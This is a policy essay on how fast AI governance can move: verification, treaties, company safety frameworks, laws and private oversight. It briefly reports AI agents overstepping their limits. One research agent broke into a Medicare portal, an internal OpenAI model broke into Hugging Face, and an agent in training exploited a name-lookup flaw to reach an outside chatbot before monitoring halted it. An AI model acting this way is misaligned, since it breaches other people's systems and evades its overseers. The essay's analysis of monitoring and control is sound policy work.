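The best evidence that AI can shorten technical work comes from formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program has certain properties. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken experts 20 person-years.

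The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof showed that the code did what its full specification required, while many of the new proofs cover narrower properties. One shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error if they run a single thread and their input stays below a set size. Still, people rarely attempted proofs on this scale before, because they cost too much.

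The software in devices that monitor data centres has to satisfy both the inspectors and the country they inspect. AI-written proofs about that software could help, because each side could run the proof checker itself and neither would have to trust the AI or the company that made it. The two sides would still need to agree on which properties to prove, and a proof about software would not prevent tampering with the circuits or the casing.

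Attackers can use similar tools. Information Age reports that Australia took several government websites offline in October 2026 to patch them urgently, after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. A monitoring device that passed its security tests one year could need new tests the next.

### Negotiating with AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might not greatly speed up treaties. This seems right about consent, because a government that thinks a treaty would weaken it has no reason to sign, even if a model could produce a hundred good drafts in an hour. Officials also need time to persuade their own ministries, legislatures and voters.

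It seems less right about bargaining. Some negotiations stall because nobody has found a deal that all sides would prefer to no deal, and AI might find one. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues had a model write joint statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and opinions within the groups moved closer together. That is a modest advantage, and the participants spoke only for themselves, whereas a diplomat has instructions from a government and may gain by hiding what that government would accept.

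Rival states would also have to decide whose model to use. China would be very unlikely to let an American company's model mediate a treaty on American and Chinese AI. Each side could consult its own model, but that would make both better at finding loopholes as well as compromises.

### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by LawAI, makes the more ambitious proposal that states use AI agents that obey their users unless an instruction would break a designated treaty. For example, if a state signed an agreement not to attack certain infrastructure, its agents would refuse an order to do so. The article presents such agents as a way for states to make credible promises when they don't trust one another and don't want intrusive inspections. It suggests that the agents are more likely to improve states' ability to make such promises than to change their willingness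 to trust.

If it worked, treaty-following AI could shorten the time between a treaty's entry into force and compliance, since a state could update its agents much faster than it could retrain an army or a ministry. It might also speed up consent where states hold back only because they expect others to cheat. But other states would need proof that a government had deployed the treaty-following version and was not running a different one elsewhere. That proof would require much the same checks on data centres that are now missing, so the proposal doesn't remove the slowest part of verification.

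The agents would also have to interpret treaties, whose wording is often deliberately vague. The article discusses having the agents apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or giving an AI treaty its own rules and a body to settle disputes. That body would add another institution to the critical path. States would also need to decide who is responsible when an agent gets the law wrong.

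Current agents do not reliably stay within much simpler limits. The one that broke into the Medicare portal was supposed to be doing research. A treaty of this kind would also not have covered that agent, because it belonged to a company and the article deals only with agents that states deploy.

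## How do fast-changing company norms affect when slower institutions should begin?

AI companies can set their own rules without waiting for a treaty or a statute, and most of the leading ones have done so since 2023. They mainly use frontier safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer describes which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. METR developed the idea in 2023 and pitched it to companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on that effort, says one of the effort's original goals was to create a "forcing function", meaning that a company would hurry to build certain protections if training a model without them would be unsafe under its own policy.

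Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months.

| Company | First version | Later versions | Strengthened or added | Weakened or dropped |
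|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March and May 2025, then five between February and July 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | The promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025; another rewrite under way by August 2026 | A separate category for AI that improves itself | Tracking of persuasion; some requirements, if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
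| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February and September 2025, April 2026 | Categories for deceptive models and harmful manipulation; earlier tracking of some risks; tighter security | Autonomy as a separate category |

Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its specific safety goals are now public targets, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

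Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet some of the later requirements alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In its next revision two months later, Google DeepMind instead began tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

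### OpenAI's pauses and Microsoft's draft code

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By August, the company had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. On 18 August it said it had stopped some training for two weeks. This was the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

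Fortune reports that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold, but the framework's wording is looser. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and the company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that recommends these safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. Ten days later, the model was already on the market, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan in order to save computing power.

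A second pause followed almost immediately. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training found a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

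On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company took 50 days after the incident to get a halt system working, but far less time to change its rules. The 35 seconds exclude the time people need to decide, so they are not directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September.

OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration because nobody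 yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review needed before a model moves to the next stage.

Microsoft is moving more slowly. On 14 September it published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, which is meant to guide their development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models. The draft ranks human control above capability and task completion, and would require models to accept being shut down. A company can adopt a rule for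 its staff in a day, but a rule about how a model behaves takes effect only after the company has trained a model to follow it.

### How quickly norms appear, spread and disappear

The second and third companies to publish safety frameworks did so three and eight months after the first. Governments then helped the practice spread. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had each voluntarily agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.

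METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists three of the sixteen original signatories as having detailed frameworks in August 2024. The March 2025 edition lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including two that were not among the original sixteen, and the count was still twelve in December 2025. Most companies that meant to publish apparently did so around the deadline, and hardly any followed in the next nine months. The December list omits six original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Some of them may have published something METR did not count, or may no longer build frontier models.

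All twelve frameworks include some protections at release and some form of accountability, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and only eight specify when the company would stop developing a model. The norm of having a framework can therefore spread faster than the norm of including specific commitments in it.

A company can withdraw a commitment almost instantly. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect the day the company announced it, whereas the EU took over eight months to postpone its high-risk rules, even though it was in a hurry. Smaller changes attract less attention. In May 2025, Anthropic edited a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied the standard to a model for the first time.

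Revisions have also become more frequent. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2025. It then issued five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every 34 days. Most of the recent changes are clarifications or improvements. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to approve outside reviewers.

### Covering the gap

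Company norms can protect people while governments are still building more durable measures. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect three months after Anthropic's change, and California's SB 53 more than seven months after it. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that it could afford them.

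This protection is weakest where safety is expensive or depends on other people. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeats a Politico report that, six months after four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release, three had not yet provided access. RAND, in a report Anthropic cites, considers the strongest level of protection against theft of model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. In 2023 Anthropic had left such requirements for more capable models largely undefined, hoping that by the time models became that capable, governments would see the danger and help.

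The later stages of a framework with if-then promises depend on agencies and agreements that take years to build. Because the early stages work without them, the framework looks sound at first. If governments take that early success as a reason to wait, the framework may stop providing enough protection before the slower institutions are ready.

Competition makes the later stages harder still. OpenAI's framework takes rivals' conduct into account, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These clauses make sense if each company would show restraint as long as the others did, as in a stag hunt, but each then needs a way to know what the others are doing. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed coordinating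 a voluntary pause with rival companies.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the check. Companies could write those rules themselves within months, but they would have trouble trusting one another's results without an outside judge.

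### From company documents into law

Lawmakers can move faster when companies have already tried a measure. The table follows four provisions from Anthropic's first safety policy through the Seoul commitments to the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. METR prints the texts of the Code and SB 53 beside those of the companies.

| Provision in company frameworks | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
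|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable tiers of risk | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds |
| A published framework | Publish one by the French summit | Give one to the AI Office | Publish one and comply with it |
| Freedom to revise | Explain changes publicly | Update it and record the reasons | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days |
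| Stopping if safeguards are inadequate | Do not develop or deploy the model | Proceed only if the company judges the risk acceptable | No duty to stop |

Legislators may well have copied the frameworks from company policies. The order of events is consistent with this, and two governments are unlikely to have invented the frameworks separately. However, similar wording does not prove copying, and Anthropic has an interest in claiming influence. The idea took two years to become law, from Anthropic's first policy to the signing of SB 53.

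The most important addition in SB 53 is the requirement that a large developer "comply with" the framework it publishes, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable for as long as it stays in the document. California left out the duty to stop, which was the most demanding part of the early frameworks. The EU included a version of that duty but lets the company judge whether the risk is acceptable.

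The law also leaves companies free to revise their policies. SB 53 had been in effect for almost eight weeks when Anthropic withdrew its main promise in February 2026, and did not prevent the change. Companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and the EU, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. Separate documents make the legal duties clearer, but they also let a company weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that a regulator can enforce.

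### Whose definitions, and how much demand for law?

A legislature that copies a company's text also adopts its view of the problem. Early frameworks focused on tests before release. OpenAI's, for instance, requires safeguards during development only at its highest level of danger. At the next level down, it requires safeguards before release and some security controls earlier. OpenAI's newer framework for regulators covers models the company has released, but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases". Yet the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

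This emphasis also comes from the EU's practice of regulating products when they reach the market, which long predates frontier frameworks. SB 53 does require some reporting on the risks of internal use. Companies benefit more clearly from setting their own thresholds under both the Code and SB 53. A regulator can punish a company for missing its own target but has much less power over a target that was too easy.

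In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now urges governments to start "establishing consensus safeguards today" and to strengthen them with experience. This may well be the quickest way to pass a first law, but the safeguards developers agree to tend to be ones they already follow, and a legislature may not return to the subject soon.

It is harder to show that norms weaken the demand for law. When Computer Weekly asked the British government in 2024 when it would push for mandatory commitments, it said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves." More than two years later, Britain still had no law giving its institute a right to test models. This is consistent with norms weakening the demand for law, but wanting to attract AI companies would have been enough reason to avoid legislation. California is evidence for the opposite effect. SB 53 was easier to pass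 there because developers were already doing most of what it required. In Tech Monitor's *AI safety commitments* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them.

### Copy the norms later, or start now?

Legislatures could let companies experiment, wait until their practices settle, and then turn the best ones into law. Anthropic's experience partly supports this approach. The company found its fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. A law that copied the 2023 thresholds would have made companies and regulators argue over levels that nobody could measure, but it would also have held Anthropic to the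 promise it later dropped.

Waiting for company norms to settle is a problem because they show little sign of doing so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because much of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. New models bring new problems while evidence about earlier problems arrives late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more capable models are available before such trials finish.

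Part of the work does not depend on the final text at all. Let W be the time until norms settle, D the time to draft and pass a law, and S the time to build a body that can judge whether companies comply. A government that does these one after another needs W + D + S. One that starts building the body at once needs only the longer of the two paths:

total = max(W + D, S)

Suppose company norms take 18 months to settle, a law takes 12, as SB 53 did, and a new body takes 36, roughly as long as the IAEA's emergency system took after Chernobyl. A government that starts each step only after the previous one finishes would wait 66 months, while one that starts building the body immediately would wait 36. Settling the norms sooner wouldn't shorten the second government's wait, because the body takes longer than the norms and the law combined.

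A public testing institute can also help norms settle. Companies disagree about thresholds partly because tests are poor, and an institute that works with several developers can compare results that each developer sees only for its own models. Staff who train on company frameworks may come to share their blind spots, so the institute would need to develop some tests of its own.

Legislators can pass a law without freezing its standards. The law can create a lasting duty for companies to publish a framework, follow it and explain changes, and let an agency raise the minimum standard as tests improve. SB 53 creates this duty but does not let an agency raise the minimum, so a company can lower its own standard as long as it explains why.

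### Private overseers

If public bodies take years to build, private regulators might be ready sooner. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, make this case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can deliver them. Every AI company must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The regulators can pay market salaries and change their rules without a vote in parliament.

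*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing a model. The private bodies could update their standards as fast as companies now update their own frameworks, and an outsider would check that developers comply.

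Both plans still need a government that can license the overseers and tell a strict one from a lax one. This is a smaller job than testing every model, but it takes much of the same expertise, because a licensing office that cannot test a model itself will struggle to notice what an overseer has missed. The market for oversight would also be very small. With about five frontier developers, an overseer that fails one of them risks losing a fifth of its possible customers, and if there are only two overseers, revoking one's licence leaves a monopoly.

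The history of credit ratings shows what can happen when supervision comes late. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use private ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, but for three decades no public body had the job of checking the rating agencies' work. Congress gave the SEC clear power to supervise them only in 2006, and the SEC's dedicated office for the job opened in 2012. Meanwhile, the agencies had expertise and official status, but they took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in the financial crisis.

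Private governance could still save time if legal protection for developers comes last. Private overseers can hire staff, write standards and run trial audits while a small public office learns to supervise them. If the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes began with the first certificates, before the office could judge them, developers would lose one reason to be careful and the public would gain no assurance in return. A legislature could prevent this by delaying the protection until the office had repeated a sample of the overseers' audits and reached the same results.

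## Is it better to begin early or to wait for evidence?

A measure with a long lead time has to begin before anyone knows exactly what it will have to do, so it may turn out to be the wrong measure. Waiting for evidence reduces that risk, but the measure may then be finished too late. People who study AI governance disagree about which mistake is worse. Some want binding limits now. Others want governments to build skills and gather information first and write most rules later, or to pass little new law until harms are clear. There is also an argument for leaving many problems to more capable AI.

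### Binding limits now

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published in November 2025. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Some AI research would be illegal, and the halt might last for decades.

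MIRI's researchers want to act before the evidence is clear because they think a halt gets harder with time. Nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, states would also have to control how people use it, which is harder to check. And if the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to about a third each year, then to give the same assurance after three years the 16-chip limit would have to fall to

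16 / 3³ ≈ 0.6

or less than one chip. This is why the draft restricts research as well as hardware. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that the draft cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself. A jump like that could leave governments with almost no warning.

The researchers note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such a risk from anything else. If the figure is even roughly right, waiting for proof is a bad policy, since nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. But they concede that the political will for a halt did not exist in 2025, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They therefore propose to begin with transparency and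 confidence-building between states, which many opponents of a halt would also support.

Binding rules can stop short of a halt. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and over a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). These groups think there is already enough evidence to act, and their letter cites that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from several whistleblowers.

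In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that meaningful treaties made in advance are nearly impossible, partly because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is while they negotiate. Talks may begin with deepfakes and jobs and later turn to military power. By then, presidents and prime ministers have little reason to trust bargains that junior officials struck with other priorities in mind. He thinks the EU's AI Act almost failed for this reason after ChatGPT appeared.

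Leicht expects agreements to come late and be narrow. His examples are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the naval race, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He wants experts to keep short, modular proposals "in the drawer" for such moments, much as Chatham House recommends for crises.

One good counterexample is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed one there. However, the superpowers had little to gain from putting them there, while they have a great deal to gain from frontier AI.

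### Little new law until harms are clear

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is a leading defender of "permissionless innovation". According to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, his rule is that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Many such laws already exist. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, his May 2025 statement to Congress, lists laws on deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and product defects.

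In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) contrasts America's "try-first" approach with Europe's "regulate-first" one. In the 1990s Congress let digital technology develop without a licensing system, and American companies came to lead nearly every part of the industry. Thierer also argues that heavy rules hurt small companies most, because large ones can afford the paperwork.

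Winter and Bullock disagree with Thierer about AI, but their example of nuclear power strengthens his case. They think excessive regulation kept nuclear plants from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Such deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an unbuilt plant would have saved.

Thierer would still allow some new federal law. He suggests giving CAISI, the US testing centre, more authority and money to oversee frontier models, and he is open to transparency duties or tailored liability rules. He mainly objects to detailed rules that apply before anyone has been harmed.

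The laws he relies on mostly apply after harm has occurred, which suits harms that a court can compensate but would be little use after a catastrophe. His test also depends on how near and how definite a threat is, but not on how long the response would take. If a threat is five years away and the response would take six, work needs to begin now.

### Rules that went out of date

Winter and Bullock agree with Thierer that governments are bad at predicting technology. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was among the best reasoning models of the time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. The law would not have covered R1, and changing the cost threshold would have required another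 bill.

Winter and Bullock say this would have made the threshold "more or less obsolete" within months, which slightly overstates the case. The $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the further training that turned the base model into R1, and the law would still have covered the largest companies' most expensive models. The history of the threshold is more worrying. Earlier versions of SB 1047 let officials update the definition more easily, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups. If so, legislators gave up flexibility to win support, and later ones may have to do the same however much evidence they have.

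Their other example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress worried about perfect digital copies of music, so it required digital audio recorders to block copies of copies and made manufacturers pay royalties. The law did not cover ordinary computers, which people soon used to copy music instead.

This law wasted effort but probably did little damage. An outdated rule does more harm if it forbids something useful, or if legislators consider the subject settled because a law exists. Waiting won't necessarily produce a rule that lasts longer. It helps most when a technology is stabilizing, and if AI progress keeps speeding up, a rule written in two years could go out of date even faster than one written now.

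### Leaving problems to later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a more ambitious argument for waiting, which is that people should work on making AI safe and leave everything else until later. On this view, if companies eventually build superintelligent AI that does not share human goals, it may take over, and no other preparation will have mattered. An AI that does what people want, however, can solve the remaining problems far better than anyone could today.

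MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. If AI will soon greatly speed up drug discovery, extra work on finding drugs by hand helps only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. For other problems, they think it makes sense to prepare now if the problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the opportunity to solve it will close before then.

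Some problems, such as a seizure of power, could arrive early. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country. That group would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance.

Opportunities can close early, partly because early agreements set precedents. The last major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments are now forming norms on autonomous weapons. Another reason is that some things, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials or replacing a leader whose term has just begun, take years even with excellent advice.

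An agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence has to be made before anyone knows who will build it first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. Until then, the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a state would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it. The two are equal on average, but the guarantee removes an 80% chance of ending up with nothing.

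This is a good argument for talking early, though the deal would be hard to make. The winner could break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such promises credible. The chance for a deal may also be closing, because a government that believes it is well ahead will ask for more than an equal share and may not want a bargain at all.

Starting now can also help governments benefit from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best AI models. Changing procurement and security rules takes time. If AI is advancing very quickly, officials who get access a few months sooner could have much better advice when they most need it.

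The test requires guessing whether problems or help from AI will arrive first, and it applies only if that help is trustworthy. MIRI's researchers doubt that it will be, arguing that early systems may be unable to work out how to make superintelligence safe, while systems capable enough to do so could themselves be dangerous. They object to leaving the safety problem itself to AI, which MacAskill and Moorhouse do not propose, since their test covers only other problems.

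They also warn against waiting for certainty, which they compare to buying home insurance after smoke has come under the kitchen door. The comparison works well for measures that, like insurance, are a small burden relative to the possible loss. It is a much weaker argument for a long halt to frontier AI, because the halt itself would be a large sacrifice.

### Capacity first, rules later

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare intensively to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI could bring a change at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years. The last assumption fits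 how slowly nuclear inspectors developed their skills.

Their list of measures includes reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, testing, and easier hiring of experts. It also includes protecting models from theft, because a government cannot usefully delay the release of a dangerous model that a foreign state has already stolen. They suggest that the US government write voluntary security standards for AI companies and then make them a condition of federal contracts, as the Pentagon already does with cybersecurity standards for its suppliers.

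The costs would fall mainly on taxpayers, though Winter and Bullock concede that audits would burden companies somewhat more than reporting does. They argue that the stakes would justify spending on a measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. They may be right, but the same reasoning would justify almost any project, so it gives a government with a limited number of experts little help in choosing among them.

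They reject a purely hands-off approach because nobody would leave the ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and very advanced AI might be as important militarily. They also reject strict precaution, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research and because AI's possible benefits, such as preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war, could be as large as its risks. Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies may themselves gain from a capable government, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, an informed agency is more likely than a panicked one to write narrow rules.

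Winter and Bullock also argued in April 2026 that measures such as a treaty banning frontier AI development had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want such measures should support their proposals in the meantime. Such a treaty still looks distant, but the MONITOR Act's plan for government approval before release suggests that what is politically possible can change quickly.

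### A worked example of waiting

An invented example shows when preparation is better than either acting now or simply waiting. Suppose a proposed rule is worth +100 if it is well designed and −60 if it is not, and that the two are equally likely. A government that adopts it now can expect

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20

If the government waits, it learns whether the design is good and adopts only a good rule, but it may by then be too late. Let p be the chance that it is still in time, and count a missed chance as zero. Waiting is then worth

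p × 0.5 × 100 = 50p

Without preparation, p is 30% and waiting is worth 15, less than adopting the rule at once. Suppose preparation costs 5 and raises p to 90%. Waiting is then worth 45, or 40 after subtracting the cost. That is twice the expected value of adopting the rule at once, even though the evidence arrives no sooner.

The result depends on the assumed numbers. The table shows when changing just one of them would make adopting the rule now the best choice.

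| Assumption | In the example | Adopting now is best if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rule is well designed | 50% | Above 79% |
| Loss from a bad rule | 60 | Below 20 |
| Value of a good rule | 100 | Above 500 |
| Chance of being in time after preparing | 90% | Below 50% |
| Value of a good rule if adopted later | 100 | Below 56 |
| Chance that the later judgement of the design is correct | 100% | Below 72% |

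Much of MIRI's disagreement with Winter and Bullock is probably about how much a good rule is worth. If a good rule might prevent extinction, it is worth far more than 500, and even a 10% chance of being late matters more than the harm of a bad rule. But if a bad rule could do equally great harm, for example by blocking a technology that would have prevented a catastrophe, the loss grows too. If the value of a good rule and the loss from a bad one are both multiplied by ten, preparing first is again the best choice, at 445 against 200.

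The case for acting now is stronger when a bad rule would do little harm. This supports early adoption of rules that are easy to comply with and repeal, such as a duty to report incidents. Waiting also helps much less than the example suggests if the later evidence turns out to be poor. This may be true of biological risk, where Anthropic's tests now settle little.

Thierer's position corresponds to a different change, in which a government that hasn't prepared would still act in time in more than 80% of cases. Preparation is then not worth its cost of 5, and simply waiting is best. That success rate is plausible for a deceptive chatbot, which existing consumer law covers, but much less plausible for monitoring AI chips.

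The example also uses a fixed waiting period. In practice, each extra year would probably improve the evidence but reduce the chance of acting in time, so a government would have to decide whether to wait and for how long.

### Lock-in and federal preemption

The harm a bad rule does depends partly on how long it lasts. Lock-in occurs when an early decision becomes hard to change because companies have organised themselves around it or legislators have turned to other issues. It is a serious risk in the United States. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

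Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a weak rule can be locked in as easily as a strict one. The argument concerns a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers and that Politico published in October 2026. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and fears that passing it would use up a rare moment of political interest and prevent stronger rules later.

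Members of Congress published two stronger bills within seven weeks, so circulating the draft was not enough to have that effect. Passing a law does not lock it in completely either. The EU amended its AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force, though mainly to postpone and simplify duties. Legislators may find it easier to relax a law under pressure from companies than to strengthen one that most voters have forgotten.

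Lock-in also matters to the American argument over whether federal law should override state laws on AI, which is known as preemption. In June 2025 Congress considered a measure that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law on AI. A later version cut this to five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal money for broadband. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

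Winter and Bullock think that the federal government should eventually be the main regulator of frontier AI, and that uniform rules are better in principle than fifty different sets. But they object to preempting state rules before federal ones exist. Congress passes so few laws that it would be unlikely either to reverse the preemption or to enact federal rules soon, so neither level of government might regulate for years.

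They also say the 2025 proposal had no precedent. With earlier new technologies, Congress overrode state laws only after settling on a federal approach, even when that approach was deregulation, as with airlines in 1978. They recommend a bill that replaces the states' transparency duties with federal ones.

Thierer wants Congress to preempt state AI laws promptly. In September 2025 he counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Most pending bills never pass, so these figures are a poor measure of the burden on companies, which Winter and Bullock called "almost purely hypothetical". Thierer argues more convincingly that one large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, because a company will usually build its product to satisfy the strictest big market. He adds that state officials lack the classified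 information needed to judge some risks. Richards, who also testified to Congress, disagreed, arguing that AI is still at an early stage, that states should keep experimenting, and that law can help innovation by giving customers a reason to trust new products.

Colorado's experience offers support to both sides. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and even Governor Jared Polis worried about its costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Polis signed a lighter replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the US Justice Department and xAI had brought against the original. The state had corrected what it saw as an early mistake without help from Congress. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, complained that the new version dropped important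 safety and testing requirements.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

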